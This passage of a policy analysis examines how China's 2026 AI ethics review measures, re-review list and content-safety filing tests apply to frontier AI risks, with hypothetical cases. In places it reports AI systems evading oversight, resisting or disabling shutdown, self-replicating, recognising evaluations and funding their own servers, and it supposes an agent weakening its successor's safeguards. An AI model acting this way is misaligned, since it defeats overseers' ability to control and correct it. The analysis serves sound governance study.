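The Beijing, Venice and London statements do not mention ethics committees or ethics review, and IDAIS's and Concordia AI's accounts of the Shanghai statement list no demand for either. The omission from the London statement stands out because Yao and Zhang signed it about two weeks after China published the 2026 AI Measures.

The closest passage is in the Venice statement, whose signatories suggested that states could give AI engineers an individual duty to protect the public interest, like that of doctors and lawyers. This duty might encourage an engineer to report a dangerous test result to an ethics committee, but it would not require anyone to review the project.

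Chinese officials, by contrast, have promoted ethics review internationally. The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) calls for a science and technology ethics review system alongside testing based on levels of risk. The scientists may have left ethics review out because they were writing for governments with very different institutions. Their statements describe what overseers should do and mostly let each state decide who the overseers should be. This would allow China to give the task to its ethics review system, though the statements don't recommend it.

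### Assessing loss of control

More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (lead writers Casper, Mindermann and Galeev, 2026), which Singapore's government published in July 2026 after a scientific meeting there. The report examines how to measure the risk of loss of control. It separates a system's capabilities from its propensities, meaning how often and why the system uses those capabilities to undermine control.

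The relevant capabilities include evading oversight, acquiring money or computing power, conducting cyberattacks and doing AI research. Casper and colleagues found growing evidence of all of them, but judged that current systems were not yet capable enough to cause a full loss of control. Researchers can already test for some warning signs, such as self-replication and resistance to shutdown. The results depend on the model, its tools, the task and how much computing power it may use, so testing the model alone may miss what an agent built on it could do.

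Casper and colleagues describe the assessment as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". A model might behave worse than anything testers find, and some models now recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Claude 4.6 mentioned being tested so often that the tests could not provide reliable evidence about its alignment. Casper and colleagues also list "clear, operationalizable red lines" among the things researchers still need to define, more than two years after the Beijing meeting.

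The scientists' central demand would require a developer to prove that a system lacks dangerous abilities. If current tests cannot rule these out, the developer may never be allowed to proceed. A government could accept that and halt the most advanced projects, or it could lower the standard of proof and approve them while some danger remained. The Venice statement sets a high standard, an analysis that would convince the scientific community, but gives no figure for how much risk may remain. An ethics committee that adopted this standard would have to decide how much to accept.

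People can also cause loss of control deliberately. Casper and colleagues mention Conway and Moltbook, projects in which existing agents act with considerable autonomy, even earning cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. An ethics committee would be better able to catch a project like this, because the developers would probably state in their plan that the agent will pay for its own servers.

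### The signatories' official posts

The scientists' ideas could reach the review rules through people who also work in China's AI governance bodies. The table lists the posts and signatures of the five most prominent Chinese participants, taken mainly from IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. The last column shows who joined the 14-member steering committee of the Singapore report.

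| Scientist | Main posts | Dialogue statements, 2023–2025 | Singapore steering committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xue Lan | Dean of Schwarzman College and director of the Institute for AI International Governance, both at Tsinghua | Signed Beijing, Venice and Shanghai | Yes |
| Zeng Yi | Director of the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Signed Oxford, Beijing and Venice | No |
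| Andrew Yao | Dean of Tsinghua's College of AI and of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Signed all four | Yes |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research | Signed Oxford, Beijing and Shanghai; took part in Venice | Yes |
| Zhou Bowen | Director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory | Took part in Shanghai but is not on the list of signatories | Yes |

Most of these are university or research posts, and some overlap. Yao, Zhang and Xue also co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), an article in Science. According to Tsinghua's introduction to the Chinese translation, Yao chairs the academic committee of Xue's governance institute and Zhang sits on it. The institute can advise officials but has no authority over ethics reviews.

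Xue and Zeng are more directly connected to official AI ethics. In 2019 the Ministry of Science and Technology appointed Xue to chair its expert committee on AI governance, with Zeng as a member. The committee issued the 2021 AI ethics norms, but its role was to write principles, not to approve projects. The IDAIS lists do not show any of the five on the National Science and Technology Ethics Commission, but they give only main posts, so some of the five could still hold seats there.

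Wei Kai, who directs the AI institute at CAICT, and his colleague Hu Naying are less famous signatories of the Shanghai statement, but they may be the most promising link between the dialogues and ethics review. CAICT belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the lead ministry on AI ethics. Hu and another CAICT researcher, Liu Bo, also contributed to the Singapore report. Officials writing guidance for ethics committees could therefore ask colleagues within their own ministry's system how to recognise a model that evades oversight. Whether they have is unknown.

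AI companies whose leaders signed the dialogues' statements could ask their own ethics committees to check projects against the red lines, without waiting for the government to change the rules. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance, signed the Beijing red lines, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of StepFun, signed in Shanghai. But AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese companies that signed voluntary international commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit had fulfilled them.

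### Whether the scientists speak for the state

The signatories represent only themselves. The Singapore report states that its contributors take part in their individual capacities, and a professor's signature does not commit any ministry. China's leaders may also mean something different by control. Contributors to DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford University discussion of Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech, thought it unclear whether the leaders worry about alignment as the international safety community understands it. They pointed to an essay published the day before the speech in the Communist Party's main theory journal, which suggested a broader idea of human control that includes preserving human judgement and power. An official who holds this view might care more about people relying too heavily on AI than about a model disabling its shutdown script.

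The objection is right about legal authority, but the scientists do have access to the government. Participants in the Beijing dialogue presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. That is the organisers' account, and expressing enthusiasm does not commit officials to anything. The Shanghai participants also met senior officials. During the conference that followed, Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who had signed the Shanghai statement, met Long Teng, a vice-minister of science and technology. Concordia AI reports that Hinton told Long AI must remain under human control. Long's ministry co-leads ethics review, but nothing in the account suggests that they discussed it.

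Official language has also moved closer to the scientists' concerns. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xi's call to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI, an American research institute, compiled the memo to show China's willingness to cooperate, so it had reason to choose encouraging quotations. But DigiChina's contributors, who were more cautious about the speech, said it was Xi's first known mention of loss of control risks specific to AI.

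Some of the proposed measures also overlap. In September 2024, TC260 suggested registering AI systems above a capability threshold, six months after the scientists had asked for registration at the Beijing dialogue. The timing doesn't prove that the scientists influenced the drafters, since experts in several countries were proposing similar schemes. Xi's call for early warning and emergency response systems also resembles the Venice proposals. But the passages MIRI quotes from his speech do not include the scientists' most demanding proposal, that a developer should have to prove a powerful model safe before training it further.

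## Which frontier AI projects the review rules catch

The 2026 AI Measures require the leader of any AI project that falls under Article 2 to apply for ethics review, but they do not make developers prove that a model is safe. Article 2 covers AI research, technology development and similar activities in mainland China that may create ethical risks for human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. The Chinese text in 清风物语 ends this list with 等方面 ("and other areas"), so the five concerns are examples. Article 2 also covers any other work for which laws or national provisions require AI ethics review.

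Training a general-purpose model fits this description because it is technology development, and the duty does not depend on a product, a public launch or an amount of computing power. Catastrophic misuse also falls within the plain wording of Article 2, since an epidemic started with a model's help would harm life and health, and a cyberattack on a city's payment systems would disrupt public order. A developer might object that extreme risks are a matter of security and not of ethics. But the 2023 Measures, which fill the gaps in the AI rules, define an ethical risk as one "identified from an ethical perspective" (CSET's translation, *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, 2025), a nearly circular definition that excludes very little.

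It is harder to show that the rules cover loss of control, because Article 2 does not name it. The best evidence comes from CCID, a research institute that supports the industry ministry's work on ethics and has advised it on regulations in this area. CCID's slide report *人工智能伦理风险与治理研究* (2025) lists loss of control (失控性风险) as one of five kinds of ethical risk from AI. It defines this as AI behaviour and effects that go beyond what people planned, understand and can control, and its examples include humans losing the ability to control AI. The slides date from four months before the draft AI rules and are not binding, but they make it hard to argue that the ministry sees loss of control as outside ethics. China Daily's *Ethical oversight aims at AI for common good* (2026), a commentary on the final rules, also counts autonomous decision-making among the ethical risks of AI.

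The duty applies only in mainland China. A Hangzhou company that moved a whole project to a subsidiary in Singapore would probably escape it. But if the company's engineers stayed in Hangzhou and only rented servers abroad, the research would arguably still take place in China.

### When the duty begins and who decides

A developer has to apply before starting the work, because the application describes the algorithms it intends to use and the products it intends to make. For a frontier model, that should mean applying before the main training run. The rules don't make clear whether earlier experiments with small test models are part of the same project, a separate project, or too minor to count.

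The 2026 AI Measures had no transition period, but a developer halfway through training in March 2026 could not claim to have started in a legal gap. The 2023 Measures already covered research that might endanger life and health, public order, the environment or sustainable development. The 2026 Measures added only human dignity to that list.

The rules can also require review of a project without anyone estimating how dangerous it is. Article 2 of the 2023 Measures, in the science ministry's Chinese text, covers work that uses 个人信息数据 ("personal information data"). Text collected from the internet contains a lot of personal information, so on a literal reading almost every large language model needs review. But the phrase appears in a clause about human research participants, and a developer could argue that it means data such as surveys and medical records. Even if that argument failed,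 the committee would be reviewing the project because of privacy.

In most cases, then, someone has to judge the risk before a project is reviewed. Under Article 9 of the 2023 Measures, the ethics committee writes the organisation's method for assessing ethical risk and guides staff in using it. Staff then assess their project, and the project lead applies for review if the assessment finds that the project falls within the scope of the rules. The 2026 AI Measures instead require an application for every project within Article 2, whatever an assessment finds. But the project lead is still the first to decide whether a project is within Article 2.

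No outside body routinely checks a decision not to apply for review. The national platform records committees and the projects on the re-review list, so a project that never went to a committee does not appear there. The rules require organisations and authorities to keep channels open for reporting violations, so a colleague who disagreed could complain, but only if they knew about the project and recognised the danger.

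Project leads in some fields have detailed guidance for making this judgement. The science ministry's *人工智能医学影像研究伦理指引*, for example, covers the ethics of AI research on medical images, from basic algorithms to clinical testing. The 2026 AI Measures contain nothing comparable for general-purpose models.

Local rules can leave developers less discretion over whether to seek review. In December 2024, the city of Chongqing issued the *重庆市科技伦理审查操作指引*, which repeats the national categories of work that need review and adds activities involving the management, development, supply and use of AI. A developer in Chongqing would find it harder to argue that training a large model fell outside the rules. But a category this wide also covers shopping assistants, and a committee that has to review everything has less time for the few projects that could do great harm.

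### How a low estimate of risk shortens the review

A project lead who applies must submit a risk assessment, but its required content is narrower than the duty to apply. The August 2025 draft, translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), would have required the assessment to cover the risks of "intended use, misuse, and abuse". The final Article 12 requires it to cover only the risks of the technology's 预期应用 ("expected application"). The ministries strengthened other parts of the same paragraph, adding measures for monitoring, early warning and emergencies. Their reason for removing misuse and abuse is unknown, and the industry ministry's explainer, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展*, does not discuss the change.

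The deletion matters a good deal for catastrophic misuse. If the expected application of the Hangzhou company's model is to help engineers write software, the company could satisfy Article 12 by assessing the risks of faulty code and leaked trade secrets, without mentioning that a criminal could use the same skills to write malware. A committee may still raise the subject, since Article 2 covers any risk a project may bring, but it would have no help from the applicant's papers.

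Lawyers' advice may further narrow the range of projects that companies submit for review. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, a note from Han Kun on human-like AI, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) write that a system must pass ethics review if it involves psychological influence, the mobilisation of public opinion, or life and health. Article 2 also covers public order and the environment, which their summary omits. They suggest that companies at the design stage first ask whether a product has features that substantially affect users' psychology, emotions or behaviour. An internal coding agent has no such features, so a busy project lead might stop at that question.

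A project lead who applies anyway may get the simplified, two-member procedure. Article 19 allows this when the likelihood and degree of ethical risk are no higher than those of routine risks in daily life. The 2023 Measures use a similar test for "minimal risks", but also allow a comparison with a health check-up. Reviewers of a medical trial can apply such a standard fairly easily, because most people have had a blood test. Daily life is a much less stable standard for AI. As coding agents become ordinary office tools, their failures become routine risks, and a committee may treat the next model as routine too, even if it is far more capable.

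Article 19 should keep frontier models out of the simplified procedure. It mentions both likelihood (可能性) and degree (程度), which most naturally means that neither may exceed the level of daily life. A very small chance of a disaster that kills thousands might pass on likelihood, but it fails on degree. A committee that multiplied the two and compared the result with the risk of crossing a road would be applying a different test. Neither set of Measures explains how the two criteria fit together, so this reading rests on the wording alone.

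Article 19 also allows the simplified procedure for small changes to an approved plan that do not increase the ratio of risk to benefit. This limit is weak for AI because its dangers and uses tend to grow together. Suppose a committee scores the original coding agent at 2 for risk and 10 for benefit. The company then gives the agent access to more of its computers, and the scores double to 4 and 20. The ratio is still 0.2, even though the risk score has doubled. The change must also be small (较小), but new permissions may take only a few lines in a settings file and so look small to the committee.

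Two safeguards in the 2023 Measures would help here, but only if a committee member suspects that something is wrong. The committee has to record why it chose a simplified review, and a member can ask for a full meeting. Neither safeguard is in the AI rules, but both should still apply through Article 35.

### The re-review list, phrase by phrase

Only projects on the annexed list need expert re-review. Under the 2023 Measures, the committee, which the developer appoints, decides whether a project belongs on the list and therefore whether outside experts will check it. The ministry's explainer repeats the list's three entries without giving examples.

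The first entry covers research and development of "human-machine fusion systems" (人机融合系统) that have a fairly strong influence (较强影响) on people's subjective behaviour, psychology and emotions, or life and health. "Fusion" suggests a close physical or mental connection, such as a brain implant. Duan and colleagues read it more widely and think companion robots may qualify because they affect emotions. That fits the concern about emotional dependence behind the review pilots, which Xinhua reported. Neither reading has much to do with frontier capability, so this entry could require expert re-review of a companion robot with a mediocre model but not of a model that can find unknown software flaws.

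The public-opinion entry covers 算法模型、应用程序及系统 ("algorithmic models, applications and systems") with two abilities: mobilising society through public opinion (舆论社会动员能力) and guiding social consciousness (社会意识引导能力). The drafters joined the two with 和, which normally means "and", although CSET translates it as "or". If it means "and", a model would need both abilities to be covered.

This is the only entry that explicitly names models, and it describes them by what they can do. A language model that can write thousands of persuasive posts could fall under it before anyone has decided what product to use the model in. It is unclear whether that ability is enough or the model must also have an audience. Duan and colleagues mention virtual presenters operating at scale and AI opinion leaders, both of which have audiences.

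The same idea appears in older rules. As Xie, Ren and Zhou explain, recommendation services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability" must register their algorithms and undergo a security assessment. These rules took effect in March 2022, but companies were still asking the government to define the phrase when CCID consulted more than ten of them, including Huawei, Tencent and Kuaishou, for its 2025 report. A frontier developer acting in good faith could struggle to tell whether this entry applied to its model. Article 26 might also exempt the model from re-review because it is registered.

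The autonomous-decision entry looks the most relevant to frontier AI. It covers research and development of 自动化决策系统 ("automated decision-making systems") with 高度自主能力 ("a high degree of autonomy"). The systems must also be 面向 ("aimed at" or "for") settings (场景) with risks to safety or personal health. Without this second condition, the entry would cover most advanced agents. A developer therefore has to ask how autonomous the system is, whether it makes decisions, and where people will use it. The rules set no numerical threshold for autonomy, such as hours of work without supervision.

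Some English summaries change this condition. Zhu (2026), in *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines*, describes systems "deployed" in safety-critical or health-risk settings. The Chinese text covers development aimed at such settings, so the duty can apply to a hospital system that has never been used outside a laboratory. Geopolitechs' commentary makes the condition too broad. It describes projects "involving highly automated decision-making" and leaves out the setting, although its translation of the annex includes it. If the setting didn't matter, the Hangzhou company's agent would almost certainly be on the list.

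### What the 2023 list adds

The three entries are older than the AI rules. They were the last three of seven on the list attached to the 2023 Measures, in nearly the same form, and the August 2025 draft carried them over. The ministries therefore chose this language before the loss-of-control incidents of summer 2026 and TC260's publication of the first Safety Framework.

The other four entries from 2023 concern biology and medicine:

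- creating new species that would greatly affect human life and health, people's values or the environment
- putting human stem cells into animal embryos or fetuses and developing them further in an animal's womb
- basic research that alters the genetic material of human germ cells, fertilised eggs or early embryos
- clinical studies of invasive brain-computer interfaces for neurological and mental illness

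These entries mostly describe acts, such as implanting stem cells in an animal embryo, that a committee can usually identify from a research plan. For the AI entries, the committee has to forecast how strongly a system will affect people or where they will use it.

The biological entries do little to cover AI-assisted weapons. They require expert re-review for a laboratory that creates a dangerous new species, but not for a company that trains a model able to explain the process. They might also miss some dangerous laboratory work, because a more contagious version of an existing virus might not count as a new species. Other Chinese rules may govern such experiments.

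In the older list, from 2023, "human-machine fusion" came directly after brain-computer interfaces, which favoured reading it as physical fusion. The entry does not follow brain-computer interfaces in the AI list, so it can more easily be read to include companion robots.

### The list against the three extreme risks

The table shows how the general duty and each entry on the list apply to the three risks. These results are inferences from the wording, because neither Duan and colleagues nor the other commentators cited here apply the list to frontier models.

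| Rule | Loss of control | Autonomy risk | Catastrophic misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| General duty in Article 2 | Probably covers it, without naming it | Covers it where unauthorised actions could harm people or public order | Covers it, but the applicant need only assess expected uses |
| Human-machine systems | Applies only if the system also has a strong effect on people | Applies to some care robots and medical devices | Does not fit weapons or cyberattacks |
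| Models that move public opinion | May bring in a general model, for an unrelated reason | May bring in a general model, for an unrelated reason | Fits mass manipulation, but not weapons or ordinary cyberattacks |
| Autonomous systems for hazardous settings | Applies if the project aims at such a setting | Fits well in such a setting, and poorly elsewhere | Does not fit a model that only advises a human attacker |

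No entry mentions weapons or cyberattacks. The closest entry, on autonomous systems, might cover an agent built to attack or defend a power station's computers. It does not cover a chatbot that helps a person make a pathogen, because the person makes the decisions.

When a model reaches an expert panel through the public-opinion entry, the panel examines whether the committee's whole opinion was reasonable, so an expert could ask why the committee had ignored the model's hacking skills. But the authority would have assembled the panel to deal with a problem of public opinion, and might not have invited anyone who knew about malware.

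### The broad and the narrow reading

A regulator could reasonably argue that the existing text requires expert re-review of frontier models. The word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", so a computer network exposed to attack may count as a setting with 安全 risks. The phrase about settings also contains 等 ("and so on"), which leaves room for similar hazards. A general-purpose model is also, in a sense, aimed at hospitals, factories and banks, because its developer hopes to sell it to all of them.

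The list's purpose supports this broad reading. Under Article 25 of the 2023 Measures, such lists are for emerging work that may create major ethical risks, which fairly describes frontier AI. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026) compares the entries with the high-risk categories in the European Union's AI Act and finds the Chinese definitions broader and more principle-based. It calls the list a "procedural trigger" for closer review rather than a formal classification of risk. A committee therefore should not treat a project's absence from the list as proof that it is safe.

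On the narrow reading, a project belongs on the list only if its plan points to a hazardous setting. The wording supports this reading, because the ministries defined the public opinion entry by what a model can do but included both ability and setting in the entry for autonomous systems. If an agent qualified just because it might one day work somewhere dangerous, the reference to setting would be redundant. The comparison also weakens any argument that the list implicitly covers weapons skills, since the drafters knew how to describe a dangerous ability and did so only for influence over the public.

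The available explanations of the rules also contain little about the most dangerous risks of frontier models. The ministry's explainer doesn't mention loss of control, weapons or cyberattacks. Wei Yiming, who chairs the expert committee on science and technology ethics for the industrial and information technology sector, called for technical work on explainable AI, monitoring the fairness of algorithms and detecting deepfakes, "and other areas", according to Zhu. Duan and colleagues give industrial robots as an example for the entry on autonomous systems, and their note uses the Chinese word for "out of control" (失控) to describe emotional manipulation. The note is about human-like AI, so it could not be expected to cover frontier models in much detail, but companies will look to notes like this when they decide whether to apply.

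Article 2 should therefore be read broadly, because the ordinary meaning of its general duty covers frontier training. CCID's inclusion of loss of control supports this reading. The list should be read narrowly, because applying it to all powerful models would disregard the condition about settings. The industry ministry, which interprets the rules, could still announce a broader reading, and the ministries can also amend the list.

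The Fudan University report on superintelligence explains why it is awkward to base AI ethics for general models on the setting of use. Yang and colleagues distinguish this approach from one based on capability. They regard the setting-based approach as the easiest to turn into policy, but point out that it assumes people can identify and sort the risks in advance. Once a system can divide up a task, choose its own methods and adapt to its surroundings, a single instruction no longer fully determines what it does. They are no more satisfied with capability as a basis, because the boundaries between levels are vague and risks can jump suddenly. Their argument concerns AI ethics in general, but it applies directly to the entry on autonomous systems, under which a developer must name a setting that a general model does not have.

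### An unreleased coding agent

Suppose the Hangzhou company finishes its model, keeps it in-house and offers no service to the public. The agent writes and tests the code for training the next model, runs overnight and has passwords for the company's computing cluster.

The project lead first asks whether this development work may create ethical risks. It may, if all the possible harms are considered, because an agent with those passwords could copy itself elsewhere or weaken its successor's safeguards. But the expected use is internal programming, and the expected harms are software faults and wasted computer time. The lead could therefore decide in good faith that there is no need to apply for review.

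If the lead applies, the project should go to a full meeting because of how much harm it could do. A committee that compared the agent with ordinary office software might still assign two reviewers instead.

The committee then checks the agent against the list. The agent works on code and has little effect on anyone's emotions. It is highly autonomous, and deciding which programs to run is arguably automated decision-making. But a software laboratory could count as a hazardous setting only on the broad reading, because the agent has access to systems that an intruder would like to control.

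The last entry to consider is the one on public opinion. The underlying model may write persuasive essays as well as it writes code, and a committee that reads the entry literally could put it on the list for that reason. The company might reasonably find this strange, because only its own engineers read what the agent writes. Most likely, the company's committee alone will review the project, if anyone does. Of the three projects, this one also has the most direct path to loss of control.

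### An agent that dispatches electricity

Suppose a power company owned by the central government develops an agent to balance supply and demand across a province. The agent decides which plants should produce more and which lines should carry the load. It can act without waiting for a human operator, and a mistake could black out hospitals.

This project falls under Article 2 because of the danger to life and public order, and it does not qualify for the simplified procedure. It also matches the entry on autonomous systems on either reading, because the system makes decisions autonomously and is planned for a setting with obvious safety risks. The company should apply for expert re-review even while the agent controls only a simulated grid, because the agent is already being developed for the real one.

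The company could try to stay off the list by having an operator confirm every action, which makes the agent look less autonomous. But an operator who receives a recommendation every ten seconds, or 360 an hour, will probably approve most of them without much thought. The rules do not specify how much human involvement takes a system below "a high degree of autonomy", so the committee would have to look at how the operators actually work.

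Expert re-review may also cover only part of the system. Suppose the power company buys the underlying model from the Hangzhou developer. The experts would examine the dispatch project described in the power company's application. They could ask about the model, but the company might know little about its training or how it behaved in the developer's laboratory. If the model had once disabled a shutdown script, the experts might never hear of it. A joint project would allow closer scrutiny, but the rules let partners recognise each other's review results, so the power company might simply accept the developer's earlier approval.

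### An open-weight model with strong biology skills

Finally, suppose a small company in Shanghai trains a model to help scientists design vaccines and plans to publish the weights so that anyone can download and run the model. The knowledge that helps scientists design vaccines could also help someone make a virus spread more easily.

Article 2 covers the project because it may endanger life and health. But the expected application is vaccine research and the expected users are scientists, so an honest applicant could write a risk assessment about inaccurate predictions and patients' data without mentioning misuse. The August 2025 draft would have required the company to assess misuse and abuse too, whereas the final text leaves it to a reviewer to think of the possibility and ask. If the company has no committee of its own, that reviewer would work at a service centre.

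The model does not fit any category on the re-review list. Its effect on life and health could be enormous, but a program that answers questions about proteins is not a human-machine fusion system in any ordinary sense. It does not mobilise public opinion. A biology laboratory is a setting with health risks, but the model gives advice and leaves decisions to the user, so it is a poor match for an autonomous decision system.

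The biological entries of 2023 do not cover the company's work either, because the company creates no organism. It could release the finished model worldwide after a single review, even though a university that used the model to make a new species might need expert re-review for that experiment.

Outside experts would have to review the project if the company connected the model to laboratory robots and let it choose and run experiments without supervision, because it would then be an autonomous system for a setting with health risks. But a user who downloads the published weights can connect the model to robots after the company has closed the project, and a user outside mainland China would have no duty to apply for review.

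## The exemption for AI services already filed with regulators

Article 26 of the 2026 AI Measures lets an organisation skip review by outside experts for a project on the re-review list if the project already falls under another regulator's controls and those controls cover ethics.

### What Article 26 allows

Under the Chinese text in 清风物语, an organisation "may dispense with expert re-review" (可不再开展专家复核) if two conditions are met. The AI activity must be subject to registration, filing, administrative approval or a similar measure, in areas such as deep synthesis, recommendation algorithms and generative AI services. Compliance with science and technology ethics must also be "a condition for approval, regulatory content" (审批条件、监管内容).

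The comma between "condition for approval" and "regulatory content" can mean "and" or "or". CSET's translation of the August 2025 draft, which has nearly the same wording, uses "and", while Geopolitechs's translation of the final version uses "or". If the comma means "and", the exemption applies only where a regulator could refuse a service on ethical grounds. If it means "or", the exemption may apply wherever the regulator's supervision involves ethics in some way.

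Article 26 removes only the expert re-review. The ethics committee still carries out the first review, and the project stays on the list, so it still needs follow-up reviews every six months and an entry on the national platform. Article 25 requires a new expert re-review when the risk of a listed project changes greatly, but it is unclear from the text whether this applies to an exempt project. A company that filed a chatbot and later let it operate users' computers might argue that the exemption still applied.

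### The older clause in the 2023 Measures

The corresponding clause in the 2023 Measures, Article 34, mentions only "administrative approval and other regulatory measures" that the state applies to listed work. Administrative approval requires an authority to agree before the work goes ahead, so an outsider can still refuse the work when that decision replaces the experts' opinion. The 2026 text adds registration and filing, though "other regulatory measures" may already have included them. If so, the ministries only made the older rule explicit.

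Article 34 also has a second sentence, absent from Article 26, that requires the approving and supervising departments and the organisation doing the work to carry out their ethics responsibilities strictly and control the risks. This duty probably still applies to AI through Article 35, but a department could argue that Article 26 covers the exemption completely and gives departments no such duty.

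### Who has to file, and when

All three sets of rules, not only those on recommendation algorithms, use the phrase "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability" to define who must file. Xie, Ren and Zhou describe how the duties differ. Under the deep-synthesis rules, both service providers and suppliers of the technology must file, and the providers must also assess new products and functions when they launch them. Generative AI services must undergo a security assessment and then either file or register. The generative AI rules do not apply to companies that only do research or only use a system internally.

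The security assessment for generative AI comes from Article 17 of the 2023 interim rules. In February 2024, TC260 set out the detailed requirements in a technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), which required providers to submit an assessment report when they filed. SESEC (2024) describes the document as setting a clear standard for the assessment.

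A national standard on the same subject, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba's and Huawei's cloud businesses and DeepSeek helped draft it. The standard is recommended, so it isn't legally binding. Bit Wise wrote in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer on the May 2024 draft, that the standard might still become binding in practice, and that the draft gave detailed guidelines on the documents developers must submit.

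### What the tests measure

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", such as incitement to subversion, pornography and harmful false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven concern other people's rights, including privacy, reputation and health. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

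| What the assessor checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data of each type | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
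| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at most 5% |

Developers can run these tests themselves or hire a third party, but Bit Wise reports that almost nobody hires one. Developers submit the test questions, their list of blocked keywords and their rules for labelling data to the authorities.

Most of the required questions concern politics and discrimination. The main question bank must include at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in those two groups, and at least 20 for each of the other 14. The 17 risks therefore account for 850 of the 1,130 questions that the standard assigns to particular risks, or about 75%. The bank of questions that the model should refuse to answer has to cover only those 17 risks.

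Some categories could include catastrophic misuse, since a conscientious tester might put a question about nerve agents under the promotion of terrorism or harm to national security. But the pass mark is an average. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 questions ask for help with a chemical weapon, and the model gives accurate instructions every time. If its other 980 answers are acceptable, it scores 98% and passes. The refusal test is stricter, but a model can still answer 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse and pass. An average makes sense when each bad answer does a little damage, as with a biased remark, but much less sense when one correct answer could help someone kill thousands of people.

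The questions also test only what a model will say, so they don't evaluate its capabilities. Bit Wise points out that the draft did not require red teaming, which means deliberately trying to get around a model's safeguards. The final methods for testing model output still rely on question banks.

The standard's tests are less relevant to loss of control. None of them checks whether a model copies itself, resists shutdown or deceives its evaluators. Some of the standard's security requirements might help a little. Developers must look for hidden backdoors, watch for malicious inputs and separate the training environment from the one that serves users. This separation is meant to prevent data leaks and improper access, but it could also make it harder for a misbehaving, publicly deployed agent to reach the systems that train its successor.

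TC260 mentioned extreme risks in its 2024 document. It told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to malware and to biological and chemical weapons, but it included no tests for these risks. The May 2024 draft of the national standard dropped the passage, as Bit Wise noted, and the final version has no equivalent. In September 2024, TC260 described most of the same dangers in the Safety Framework, which doesn't require anyone to test for them before filing.

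However, Bit Wise reports that the authorities also get access to a model before its release and run their own tests, which may differ from those in the published standard. These could check for hacking skills or weapons knowledge, but the extra demands we know about suggest more of the tests already in the standard. NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, said that provincial offices of the Cyberspace Administration often wanted higher scores than the draft required. It advised developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000, and to show a refusal rate of at least 97%.

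### Whether filing includes ethics

The exemption applies only if the filing regime also covers science and technology ethics. It arguably does, because Article 7 of both the recommendation rules and the deep-synthesis rules requires providers to have a system for science and technology ethics review. The content tests also cover discrimination and privacy, which are ethical concerns. Geopolitechs also writes that companies must submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm. But the 2026 AI Measures, which it translates in full, contain no such duty, so any such requirement would have to come from the filing rules or from how officials apply them.

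The national standard gives little support. It does not require science and technology ethics review, and the only kind of ethics in its list of risks is "business ethics", which appears under commercial violations.

Relying on a company's own ethics system would also make the exemption circular. Expert re-review is meant to let outsiders check the work of the company's ethics committee. If filing "includes" ethics only because the company has shown that it has a committee, the company would be exempt from that outside check just for having a committee.

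The industry ministry's explainer repeats Article 26 and adds that it effectively reduces the compliance burden on companies. It doesn't name any filing that qualifies for the exemption or an authority that decides which filings do.

Two notes from the law firm Han Kun, published a day apart in April 2026, give similar interpretations of the clause. Duan and colleagues give the example of a company that has completed its security assessment and algorithm filing under the new rules on human-like AI services. If that filing process has made ethics a condition for approval, they write, the company need not apply separately for expert re-review. This leaves open whether the process has done so. Human-like AI services also aren't among the three areas that Article 26 names, so the example depends on the article's use of 等 ("and so on"). Xie, Ren and Zhou limit the exemption to completed filings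 that include an ethics review, and don't identify any that do.

In practice, the company may decide for itself whether the exemption applies. It is responsible for applying for expert re-review, so it can use the exemption by not applying. The 2023 Measures require the ethics committee to judge whether a project is on the list, but neither set of Measures requires anyone to judge whether the exemption applies. The authorities might later notice that there was no re-review, because the project's entry on the national platform has to include the results of its review and re-review. If the company was wrong about the exemption, it would have committed a violation by carrying out listed work without the required re-review, so a cautious company would ask the provincial department first.

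The industry ministry could settle the question, since it interprets the 2026 AI Measures together with other departments. It would need the Cyberspace Administration's help, because that agency runs the filing process and knows what its officials examine. The provinces may also give their own answers, since Article 34 of the Measures lets them write detailed rules. The pilot programme that Xinhua reported in May is also meant to find practical ways to carry out reviews. Companies in Zhejiang and Shanghai could then face different versions of the exemption.

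### A public chatbot and a laboratory model

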